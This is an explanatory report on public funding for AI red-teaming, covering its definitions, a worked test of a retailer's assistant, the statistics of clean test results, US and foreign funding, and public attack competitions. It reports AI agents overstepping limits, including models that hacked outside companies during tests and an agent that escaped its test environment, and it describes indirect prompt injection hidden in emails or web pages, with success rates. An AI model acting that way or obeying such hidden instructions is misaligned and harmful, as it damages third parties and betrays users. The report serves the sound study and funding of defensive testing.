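# Public funding for AI red-teaming: research on methods, shared test beds and the supply of skilled testers

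## What is AI red-teaming, and what does it take to do it?

AI red-teaming is structured adversarial testing of an artificial intelligence system. Testers try to make the system fail, under agreed rules and with careful records, to find its flaws, its harmful outputs and the ways people could misuse it. The testers may be people typing at a chatbot or programs that generate thousands of attempts (automated red-teaming). The system may be a bare language model or an AI agent, which is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or an email account. AI companies test their own models this way, hire outsiders to do it, and sometimes open the work to the public. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes a 2023 event at the hacker conference DEF CON as the largest such exercise ever. Several governments also run or pay for this kind of testing.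 The term is popular, but its meaning is not fully settled.

### Origin of the term

The name comes from war games. Majumdar and colleagues trace it to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation working for the US government, used red for the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the US military's formal use of "red team" to the 1960s. In the 1980s the National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified computer systems as an outsider would, and computer security took up the practice. The US Army later taught its officers a broader version, in which the red team questions the assumptions behind a plan. The term therefore came into AI with two meanings, imitating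 an enemy and questioning a plan, and people still disagree about which one counts as red-teaming.

In computer security, a red team has a fairly definite target. It gets a network, rules that put some systems off limits, and a goal such as reaching a particular server. An AI system offers no comparable target, because it has no fixed list of ways to fail. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) explains how the failures differ. Common software flaws tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a form that accepts input it should reject, and a small code change often removes them. AI models fail in ways that people do not predict, often for reasons that are hard to work out. Some of their weaknesses have no known fix. Researchers have spent over a decade studying doctored images that fool image classifiers, with little progress. Ordinary computing has a few such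 cases too, among them the Spectre flaws in processors. Many of the harms from AI also involve no attack, as when a chatbot worsens a distressed user's state of mind.

Before a red-teaming exercise begins, somebody has to decide what will count as failure. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 past exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. They found that the instructions differ along thirteen dimensions, including their length, the expertise they require of testers and whether they define harm. One set simply told testers to make the AI behave badly, while another named a single risk area and listed its subcategories. Two teams that test the same system for the same harm may have almost no instructions in common. The researchers conclude that coverage is a design decision.

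### Two definitions in US bills, and a dispute

Members of the US Congress tried to define AI red-teaming in two bills in 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) defines it in one line as "structured adversarial testing efforts of an artificial intelligence system". Senator Todd Young introduced the bill on 26 February with cosponsors from both parties, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists it among the bills that went into the larger Great American AI Act.

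The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a longer definition. It defines red-teaming as "structured testing in a controlled environment simulating real-world conditions, using adversarial methods" to look for harmful outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks of misuse. The House recorded the bill as H.R. 8516 on 27 April, with the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte as sponsors.

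Most of the House wording matches President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order described testing as "often" done in a controlled environment and "most often" done by teams using adversarial methods, but the House drafters made both mandatory. They also dropped the order's mention of collaboration with developers and removed discriminatory outputs from the list of examples. Read literally, their definition excludes tests on a product that customers already use, since nobody controls that environment. The Senate definition would include such tests, though it doesn't specify what the testers are looking for. Neither definition specifies who should test, with what resources, or how anyone should document the results. Feffer and colleagues made the same complaint about the executive order in 2024. A funding agency that copied either definition into a call for grants would have to add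 these details itself.

Both bills include the word "adversarial", but practitioners disagree about whether red-teaming has to be adversarial. Sinha and colleagues consider imitating an adversary its defining feature. They want AI testing to join the existing institutions of computer security, because attackers target the weakest point of a system whether or not that point involves AI. In December 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing for people from universities, government and companies. The participants generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods, and acknowledged that the field had no best practices for it. But CSET noted in a footnote that some red-teamers think the practice now includes safety testing in which nobody plays an attacker.

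*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team imitates both scammers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. Majumdar and colleagues go further and object to treating red-teaming as strictly adversarial. They want a collaborative inquiry that starts before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all.

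Part of this disagreement is about the word "adversarial". A tester who plays a confused pensioner to find failures has an adversarial purpose, even though the role itself isn't adversarial. If purpose is what counts, both bills cover what Microsoft does. The remaining disagreement is about scope, which affects cost because an inquiry into a whole project needs lawyers and managers as well as hackers. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) gives some support to the wider view. It links the field's adversarial origins to its narrow coverage, with testers concentrating on risks that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about, or that have already caused public controversy.

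### Benchmarks, elicitation and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so anyone can run it on any model. Red-teamers change what they try in response to what the system does, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) singles out as an advantage. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft add that a benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already thought of. When newer models seemed likely to be more persuasive, the Microsoft team wanted to know whether a criminal could use one to automate a scam, so they connected a model to speech software and built a working demonstration.

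However, according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), automated methods blur the boundary between red-teaming and benchmarking, and some products sold for red-teaming are better classed as benchmarks. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* surveys 23 tools and distinguishes programs that run a ready-made set of prompts from frameworks in which testers build their own tests. Findings from one activity can also be used in the other. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company used testers' prompts as seeds for automated tests that it could rerun cheaply on later models.

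Capability elicitation is the attempt to find out the most a model can do, whereas a red-teamer usually wants to know what the model will do despite its safeguards. A model might be able to write working malicious code but reliably refuse to. Elicitation would then reveal a dangerous ability, while red-teaming the refusals might find nothing. CSET found that people often use the two terms interchangeably. It suggested that a test of safeguards should perhaps always include a version of the model without them. Without that comparison, a harmless answer could mean either that the safeguard worked or that the model did not know how to help.

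An audit judges whether a system or an organisation meets criteria set in advance. Feffer and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier writers that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one risks reducing how much people share about possible weaknesses. This is probably because staff who expect to be judged have less reason to point testers towards the parts that worry them.

### One exercise from start to finish

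Suppose a furniture retailer wants to put an AI assistant on its website to answer questions, read customers' emails, look up orders and issue small refunds. Before launch, the retailer hires a red team.

The team begins with the harms and writes a threat model, which CSET defines as a description of the system, its relevant vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might arise. The team settles on three harms: the assistant gives one customer's address to another, pays a refund that the rules forbid, or misinforms a customer about the legal right to return goods. A thief might try to get the address, whereas a customer who asks in good faith could receive the bad legal advice. The choice of harms also determines what equipment the testers need. CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its vault. Lockpicks help them test the doors, but would only arouse suspicion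 if they planned to talk an employee into letting them in.

The retailer then recruits testers. It needs someone who knows how attackers hide instructions in emails, someone who knows consumer law, and former call-centre staff who know what angry customers say. If many of its customers write in Polish, it also needs a Polish speaker. What the exercise finds depends on who takes part and for how long. In the cases that Feffer and colleagues studied in 2024, crowdworkers under time limits kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce, and harder ones could go untested.

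The retailer then has to decide which version of the assistant to give the testers. Testing an early version without safeguards would reveal the model's underlying tendencies, but the results may be out of date by launch. Testing the live product would give the most accurate results, but customers would already have encountered the same faults. Ahmad and colleagues describe these trade-offs for OpenAI's models. The retailer picks the near-final version and connects it to a copy of its order system filled with invented customers, so that a successful attack exposes no real address. It also writes instructions explaining what the assistant is for, which harms matter and what is off limits.

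During the exercise, the testers record the full conversation for every attempt, the version of the assistant, any action it took, and how serious they think the result is and why. A finding is a recorded case in which a tester made the system fail. It includes the steps needed to repeat the failure, so that engineers can confirm it.

A person, a written rule or another AI model grades each attempt as a success or a failure. Refunds are easy to grade because the order system logs them. Grading legal advice takes someone who knows the law. Graders of every kind make mistakes. The grades yield an attack success rate, which is the share of a stated number of attempts that produced the unwanted behaviour. If 9 of 300 refund attempts worked, the rate is 3 per cent. A team with more time, or one that knew which nine approaches had worked, would get a different rate from the same assistant.

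After testing, the team reports its findings. For *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 practitioners, who agreed that a report needs the threat model, the details of the method, the harms that testing produced, and information that someone can use to reduce those harms.

Red teams usually leave others to fix the faults they find. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams develop the remedies. The retailer's engineers could train the assistant further or filter its outputs. They could also accept that some customers will always manage to persuade it, and use ordinary software to block any refund that breaks the rules. Sinha and colleagues favour adding layers of protection like this around the model, since nobody can make the model itself fully secure.

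Finally, the testers return to repeat the nine successful attempts and try variations, because a repair may stop one phrasing but miss another. They also check that customers with a valid claim still get their money.

The retailer could have improvised very little of this. It needed methods for finding failures and for deciding whether an attempt had succeeded. It also needed a place to test, with invented customers, working tools and complete logs. This is a small test bed as the U.S. Senate bill uses the term, and the bill's sponsors also propose a federal programme for such facilities. Finally, it needed people, several of them with knowledge unrelated to AI. A shortage of any one of these limits the others. For instance, a team without programmers has to use tools with ready-made interfaces and accept the threat models their makers chose. Ahmad and colleagues concede that external red-teaming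 in OpenAI's style takes so much time and money that organisations with fewer resources may be unable to do it at scale.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the testers also tried 520 times to obtain another customer's address and failed every time. The retailer still could not conclude that the assistant does not leak addresses. As CSET puts it in its account of the workshop, red-teaming can show that a flaw exists but cannot guarantee that there is none.

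A clean result is weaker evidence that a flaw is absent when the flaw is rare. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of exposing the flaw, the probability that *n* attempts all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A test of 520 attempts would miss a flaw that appears once in 10,000 attempts about 95% of the time, and a busy assistant may hold 10,000 conversations in a day.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a run of clean attempts should change someone's mind. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that the fault appears once in 1,000 attempts or once in 2,000. After 520 clean attempts, the odds on the worse rate shrink by a factor of (0.999/0.9995)^520, or about 0.77, so the person's belief in it falls from 50 per cent to roughly 44. If the two rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result would divide the odds by about 14,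 which makes it strong evidence about common faults. Clean attempts are weak evidence about very rare ones. If the worse rate were below about 1 in 70,000 and the other were half that, even 100,000 clean attempts would not halve the odds. No number of clean attempts could prove that the assistant cannot leak an address, but a single leak that others can reproduce comes close to settling that it can.

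These figures assume independent attempts drawn from a fixed set. Skilled testers can do much better. Kaur imagines a campaign that succeeds nine times in ten against a flawed system and one time in ten against a sound one. If the campaign fails once, the odds that the system is flawed drop ninefold. Achieving the same drop with independent attempts would take some 4,400 clean prompts at the 1-in-1,000 rate. A campaign that succeeds nine times in ten against both kinds of system has a high attack success rate, but its failure would be no evidence of safety. Kaur's rates are hypothetical. Measuring them for a real team would require testing that team on systems with a known flaw and on copies without it.

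## Is there a case for public money, and what has it paid for so far?

A single company has little reason to pay for a study of how often red teams miss a known flaw. Suppose such a study cost $1 million and saved each of ten AI developers $300,000 of wasted testing. Together they would save $3 million, but a developer that paid for the whole study itself would lose $700,000, and its nine rivals would get the results for free. Economists call such results a public good because one firm's use of them leaves just as much for the others, and whoever pays cannot easily stop the others from using them.

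### Why developers might pay too little

DARPA, the US military's research agency, relies on a version of this argument. In 2026 it launched AI Forge, a university research programme, with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds academic science. According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, the guide to the programme's first round, the problems that arise when armed forces use AI "lack immediate commercial payoff", so private industry leaves them underfunded. DARPA gives no figures for what companies already spend. It reports that eight leading AI companies attended a workshop in January 2026 and agreed on the list of problems, which at least suggests that they consider them unsolved.

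The public-good argument supports public funding for research on testing methods, but it does little to justify paying for a company's routine testing. A developer keeps most of the benefit when it tests its own product before launch, and a list of attacks that work on one model may be of little use to a rival. In contrast, everyone who tests AI can use a method for judging whether a finding is real, or how much confidence to place in a test that finds no problems.

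Another argument for public money is that a company that pays for its own red-teaming also chooses the testers, the time they get and what they may attack. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, write that organisations frequently give red teams too few resources, restrict what they may attack, or have no means of making anyone fix what they find. They are describing red-teaming of organisations' own computer networks, but a company has the same incentives when outsiders test its models. For security audits, they recommend rotating the assessors, keeping auditing separate from paid advice and letting the government make spot checks. Most of these measures need rules more than money, and a rule could also require developers to pay for independent testers. Public funding adds a customer other than the developer, with interests of its own.

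Some of the harm also falls on people who have no contract with the developer. Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that some of its models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters). OpenAI had reported that one of its agents escaped a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. A developer that doesn't bear the whole loss from such an accident will tend to spend too little on preventing it. The textbook remedy is to make the developer pay for the loss, through liability or a levy, whereas a subsidy makes taxpayers pay for protection from a product that somebody else sells. A better, practical argument for public money is that the next company in Hugging Face's position can't order a test of an unreleased model, but a government might get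 one on its behalf.

Finally, some tests need knowledge that companies don't have. Gekker and colleagues argue that no commercial red team can fully imitate the best-resourced state hackers. Chemical weapons may be a similar case, because a government knows more than a software company about which questions should cause alarm.

DualChem shows how this can work. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed this test with the US government's AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and published it on 28 October 2026. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The government chose chemistry as the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark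 through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on realistic chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them.

Scale ran about 30 models on the test. They generally answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent. More worryingly, models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Scale keeps the questions private because models tend to score too well on tests that circulate widely. DualChem is a benchmark, so it does not count as spending on red-teaming, but a red team could start from its finding that models often recognise a risky request and still answer it.

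### Three objections

A strong objection to public funding is that the developers have far more money than any public testing programme, as well as the newest models and many of the people who understand them. AI Forge depends on companies to supply universities with computing power and models, and a public project set up this way can only study what the companies agree to share. In NSF's announcement, Matthew Marge, the programme's manager at DARPA, described research that needs both massive scale and deep, mission-driven work, and that neither companies nor universities can easily do alone.

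Public bodies can still contribute. The NIST centre has published assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and of two GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai. The developers had released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so the centre could run the models without asking for access. Research on grading, or on how many attempts a test needs, can often use such models too. The case for public money looks weakest where it would duplicate a developer's own testing of a model whose inner workings only the developer can examine.

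Public projects can also be out of date by the time they finish. Scale and the NIST centre announced their partnership in February 2025, and its first benchmark came out 20 months later. Even the Federation of American Scientists, which urges the government to make AI assurance and security a research priority, warns in the same memo that traditional bureaucracy could leave federal efforts "perpetually behind the curve".

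DARPA has responded by moving faster, with AI Forge projects that last a year and a list of problems that the agencies revise every six months. They had replaced the first list by November 2026, before any project from the first round could have ended. Frequent revision keeps the agenda current, but a university may hire people to work on a problem that is dropped from the next list.

The delay matters less for research on statistical methods than for collecting prompts that defeat today's models, which may fail after the next update. One of the NIST centre's reports, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis, and this advice will also apply to future AI models.

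A third worry is that public money replaces private money. If a developer would have paid for a study anyway, a grant for it saves the developer money but produces no additional research. Some official language raises this suspicion. DARPA tells AI companies on its programme page that the programme lets them "leverage the brainpower of the nation's top university talent". But it also hopes that early public research will make companies more willing to invest in the same problems later, which would increase private spending instead.

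Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger for AI red-teaming. That would require comparing what companies spent on similar work before and after the grants, and companies rarely publish such figures. Grant terms can still limit the damage. GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform, says in *About AI Forge* that projects should release their work under permissive open-source licences. A small developer, a hospital or a foreign testing institute could then use the results, even if a large developer would have paid for the same research and kept it private.

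### A survey that ranked red-teaming highly

Advocates of public funding can also cite a survey in which Gekker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND or the security company Irregular, asked more than 20 specialists what would most improve AI security. In their published list of the ten most cost-effective priorities, "specifications for top-tier AI security red-teaming" came second.

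The term there refers to attacks on an AI company itself. The specifications would tell the company how to hire people to try to steal its model weights, learn its research secrets or sabotage its computing. Those testers might need stolen staff credentials, malicious software or physical access to a building. Their job is different from talking a chatbot into giving dangerous advice. The item closest to AI red-teaming as developers use the term came fifth. It is a proposal to model how AI agents could attack the infrastructure that hosts them, and it includes standard tests of whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

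The researchers invited 30 people to preliminary interviews and spoke to five. From those conversations they drew up about 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts, out of about 20 invited, estimated how much effort each project would take. Two researchers searched public sources for existing work on each one. The final score was

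cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1)).

"Cost" in this survey includes organisational difficulty as well as money, so the ranking is a poor guide to value per dollar. The last term divides the credit for solving a problem equally among everyone already working on it and one newcomer. This favours projects that nobody has started. It also favours projects whose existing work is secret, because the researchers could count only public work.

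Before averaging, the researchers also converted the ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the scoring guide. A 5 therefore counts ten times as much as a 4. The red-teaming specifications averaged 18 for importance, far below the 46.89 of the top project, a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage. At least one person must have rated the specifications 5, because the average could not otherwise exceed 10.

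A single vote could have changed the ranking. If all fourteen participants rated the specifications and one had given a 4 instead of a 5, the average would have fallen from 18 to about 11.6 (a drop of 90/14), and the cost-effectiveness score from 1.27 to about 0.82. That would have put the specifications below incident-response plans (1.00) and risk management for AI agents (0.84). The participants also disagreed more about the specifications than about most projects. The standard deviation of their original ratings was 1.22, compared with an average of 0.89 across all 68 projects.

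The specifications rank second in the cost-effectiveness table only because the researchers left out protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems, which already appeared among the most important priorities. On the raw scores, the specifications came third, behind a hub for security resources (2.29) and the auditing protocols (1.74).

Three of the paper's researchers, Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI companies and governments. Lahav and Nevo co-founded the company and own shares in it. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses all this and acknowledges that its recommendations, including the red-teaming specifications, could enlarge Irregular's market. Another contributor co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND gave the disclosures to independent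 reviewers and asked them to look for bias in the method.

The researchers found the survey's participants largely through professional networks, and acknowledge that this may have skewed the sample. A panel recruited another way might have voted differently. They also asked participants what was worth doing, but not who should pay for it. The survey is reasonable evidence that some well-placed people want better standards for attacking AI companies' defences, but very weak evidence for public spending on testing what models do.

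### What Congress gave NIST

Figures for public spending on AI safety often mix up the amount a president's budget requests, the amount Congress appropriates and the amount an agency later spends. The agency may spend less than Congress appropriated.

Congress appropriated $1.847 billion for NIST for the 2026 financial year, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*. AI accounts for a small part of this, because NIST sets standards in many fields, from measurement to cybersecurity. An explanatory statement that went with the bill tells agencies how Congress wants them to divide the money. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the statement as setting aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's work on AI, with "up to $10,000,000" of that for the testing centre.

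News coverage of the bill often reported $10 million for the centre and $45 million for other AI work, a figure reached by subtracting the $10 million from the $55 million total. The official wording set the total as a minimum and the centre's share as a maximum, so NIST could have given the centre less and still complied. These figures don't show what the centre spent, or how much of it went on red-teaming.

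In June 2026 the agency presented its plans for the following year. According to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), the president's request would raise the centre's budget from $11.0 million, slightly above the ceiling in the explanatory statement, to $28.0 million. The request would also cut funding for the laboratories that do most of NIST's research from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. A draft from the House of Representatives would have cut it slightly further, to $725.4 million.

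NIST's laboratory budget had already fallen by about $13 million in 2026, even though the agency's research account grew by $392 million that year. Members of Congress directed $405.3 million of the account, more than the whole increase, to projects they had picked for particular places. The account's growth therefore does not show that public investment in AI testing is growing.

The centre's output is easier to trace than its spending. NIST lists assessments of Chinese models, reports on statistics and on monitoring AI systems after release, and an agreement to help the federal procurement agency evaluate AI before purchase. It also lists advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. A draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Some of this work is red-teaming, but much of it concerns benchmarks, measurement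 and standards. If half of a $10 million budget went to red-teaming, which is a guess and probably a generous one, the country's main civilian testing centre would spend $5 million a year on it.

### AI Forge

AI Forge has a budget for university-led research, which could pay for work on methods that the NIST centre is too small to do. The July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy for AI, had called for such a programme. The programme covers interpretability (why a model does what it does), control (how to keep AI systems within limits that people set) and robustness against deliberate attack.

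The first-round guide listed fifteen research challenges, five in each area, and two of them mention red-teaming. One is to develop tests that predict how an AI agent will perform on a real mission, with realistic test beds and red-teaming that looks for deception and for agents that drift away from their goals. The other is to turn the findings of red-teaming exercises into standard tests that others can repeat. DARPA has military users in mind, but a retailer testing its shopping assistant would face similar problems. The remaining thirteen challenges include tracing the origins of an AI system's components, securing systems that learn continuously, and checking scientific results that human experts can no longer judge. These are AI safety research in a wider sense, and a tally of spending on red-teaming should leave most of them out.

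DARPA issued *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information, on 1 June and gave universities three weeks to describe what they could do. It received nearly 130 responses. The launch letter, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, mentioned projects of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher", lasting up to a year. GovSignals reports a tighter first-round limit of $1.5 million per project, including labour and overheads, with computing costs on top. At that limit, one project for each of the fifteen challenges would have cost $22.5 million before computing, more than twice the 2026 ceiling for the NIST centre.

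Each university could submit one proposal, on one challenge. A governing council chose which teams to invite to a pitch day and would then pick the winners. National laboratories and federally funded research centres could not take part, even as partners. Lead researchers had to be US citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign participants needed approval before the pitch. These rules suit a national security programme, but they exclude some of the people and institutions that know the most about testing.

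In August 2026 the GovSignals page showed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. DARPA and its partners do not appear to have announced any awards by early December. The sums in the launch letter are therefore offers and do not yet count as money spent. So far AI Forge has produced an agenda and a list of interested universities.

That agenda has already changed. By November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed nine challenges under four headings. The new heading, AI assurance, covers checking results that exceed human expertise and maintaining justified trust in a system as conditions change. The first-round titles about benchmarking and predictive evaluation are gone. Red-teaming could still fit under assurance, or under a challenge about attackers who adapt, but no title in the second list is specifically about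 improving tests. A university that wants to study how well red-teaming works would have to present the study as part of something else.

### Tests that the public cannot see

Public money produces a public good only if other people can read the results. Events in 2026 showed that the US government may withhold them.

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal agency for civilian cyber defence, 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.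 NIST has only a consulting role. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. It leaves the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Most of this is capability elicitation. The order doesn't cover testing whether a model's safeguards hold, and it provided no money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves the resources for designing the tests unclear. It adds that a voluntary scheme could miss important models if developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. One clause of the order asked budget officials to look for existing grants that could support "advanced AI vulnerability detection". This more likely means using AI to find flaws in software than finding flaws in AI, because the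 surrounding clauses are about defending ordinary computer systems.

On 3 August a White House official told Reuters that the administration had finalised the tests. The official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results.

Meanwhile, the NIST centre had reportedly lost some of its freedom to publish. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a June Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed sources said administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new order. On 30 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about the reported pause, asking them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier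 AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help later researchers, and that the centre's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Budd did not object to the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with the centre.

The pause was partial. NIST's releases since June include assessments of two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, as well as the draft guidance on measurement and joint work with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced AI for the British government. The choice of models is consistent with an administration willing to publicise the weaknesses of foreign products, but two assessments are too few to show that this is a policy.

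The secrecy began before June. The Congressional Research Service notes that the centre's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. In May 2026 the centre signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). The Commerce Department removed the section of its website about these agreements the same month, without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In April the White House had removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started.

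On 1 September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices for records it had requested on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It wants the text of the voluntary framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the framework (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The group argues in its complaint (Protect Democracy, 2026) that the records will lose their value within weeks, partly because two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. It also alleges that the framework has no legal authority and lets officials choose which companies can release their products. The order describes the reviews as voluntary, although the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has separately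 required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

Some secrecy is defensible. A report that explains exactly how to make a model plan a cyberattack would help attackers, and developers might refuse access if the government published their trade secrets. But a funder can publish a method and withhold the dangerous details. Scale did roughly this with DualChem, publishing the overall results but keeping the questions private. If a government classifies the method as well, other testers cannot check or reuse it, so the public-good argument no longer justifies the spending, though the argument from classified knowledge still might.

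### Other countries

Transformer describes UK AISI as the British government's main office for overseeing advanced AI, and contrasts its standing with that of the American centre, which the White House easily sidelined. The British government announced an initial £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that became the institute. That sum covered several years and much more than red-teaming, but it was far larger than a $10 million annual ceiling. In 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million, partly contributed by companies, for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Most of that research is on safety more broadly than red-teaming.

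In 2024, Canada's government promised C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute. In 2025, the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing the risks of general-purpose AI, to help it enforce the EU's AI Act. This is closer to buying tests than to funding research on how to test. Singapore based its institute at the Digital Trust Centre, which the government had set up in 2022 with S$50 million for research on trustworthy digital technology more broadly. Singapore also ran a red-teaming exercise on cultural bias in late 2024, with participants from nine Asian countries. Japan's institute published a guide to red-teaming methods in September 2024. It was a small project, and any developer can use the guide for free.

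The sums above were announced in different years for institutions with different duties, and they do not show what each government has since spent. None is broken down to show funding for AI red-teaming, so they cannot be used to rank countries by their support for it.

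## Which ways of finding failures most need research?

Red teams mainly look for failures by recruiting experts, opening the work to the public, running programs that generate attacks, or combining people with programs. AI developers fund all four methods and are quickly improving the automated one. They have published much less on which method finds the most failures for a given cost, or on how many failures every method misses. Public research funding would probably add the most on those two questions.

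### Expert testers

Expert testing begins with a list of concerns. The developer's staff usually write it, because they see the early results, and then recruit outsiders with relevant knowledge, such as chemists, lawyers or speakers of a particular language. Ahmad and colleagues recommend adding questions to each subject on the list about who might cause a harm and who would suffer it. OpenAI gives experts open-ended instructions in exploratory exercises, but in structured ones it may set the subject, the threat model and the form of the report.

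The experts then work by informed trial and error. They ask for something, read the answer, guess where the weakness is and try again. This can uncover problems that nobody had anticipated, and so nobody could have written an automated test for. For example, testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice.

Expert red-teaming has drawbacks besides the fees. It exposes experts to disturbing material. An expert who discovers a dangerous technique may spread it, and access to an unreleased model can give an outsider an unfair advantage in research or business. Ahmad and colleagues expect the work to get harder as models improve, because fewer people will know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

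A panel also tends to miss whatever its members know little about. According to research that Majumdar and colleagues cite, most employees who red-team for their companies have limited knowledge of languages, cultures, history, law and ethics. The tools matter too, because a chat window encourages exploration while a data-labelling form steers testers towards specific tasks. A good experiment would give similar panels the same system but different hours, briefs and tools, and compare what they found. Developers have little reason to run this experiment because they would be paying for the same test several times.

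### Open public exercises

A public exercise lets anyone try to make an AI system fail, usually for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with sponsorship from UK AISI and several developers. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools and a harmful goal. Contestants saw the agent's responses immediately and could refine their attacks. An AI grader gave quick verdicts, and experts from the British and American institutes heard appeals.

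Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. Every model eventually failed at every type of task. The most successful attacks were indirect prompt injections, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. They worked 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed into the chat. The paper's overall success rate is 12.7 per cent, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only 3.4 per cent. At least part of the gap arises because the paper's rate is per user session, and a session can contain many attempts.

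A successor competition covered only indirect prompt injection and also required the agent's final answer to hide the attack from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan has continued the competition, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The report also describes a three-week bug bounty against agent software in real use, which it calls the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date. Reflection is one of the bounty's sponsors.

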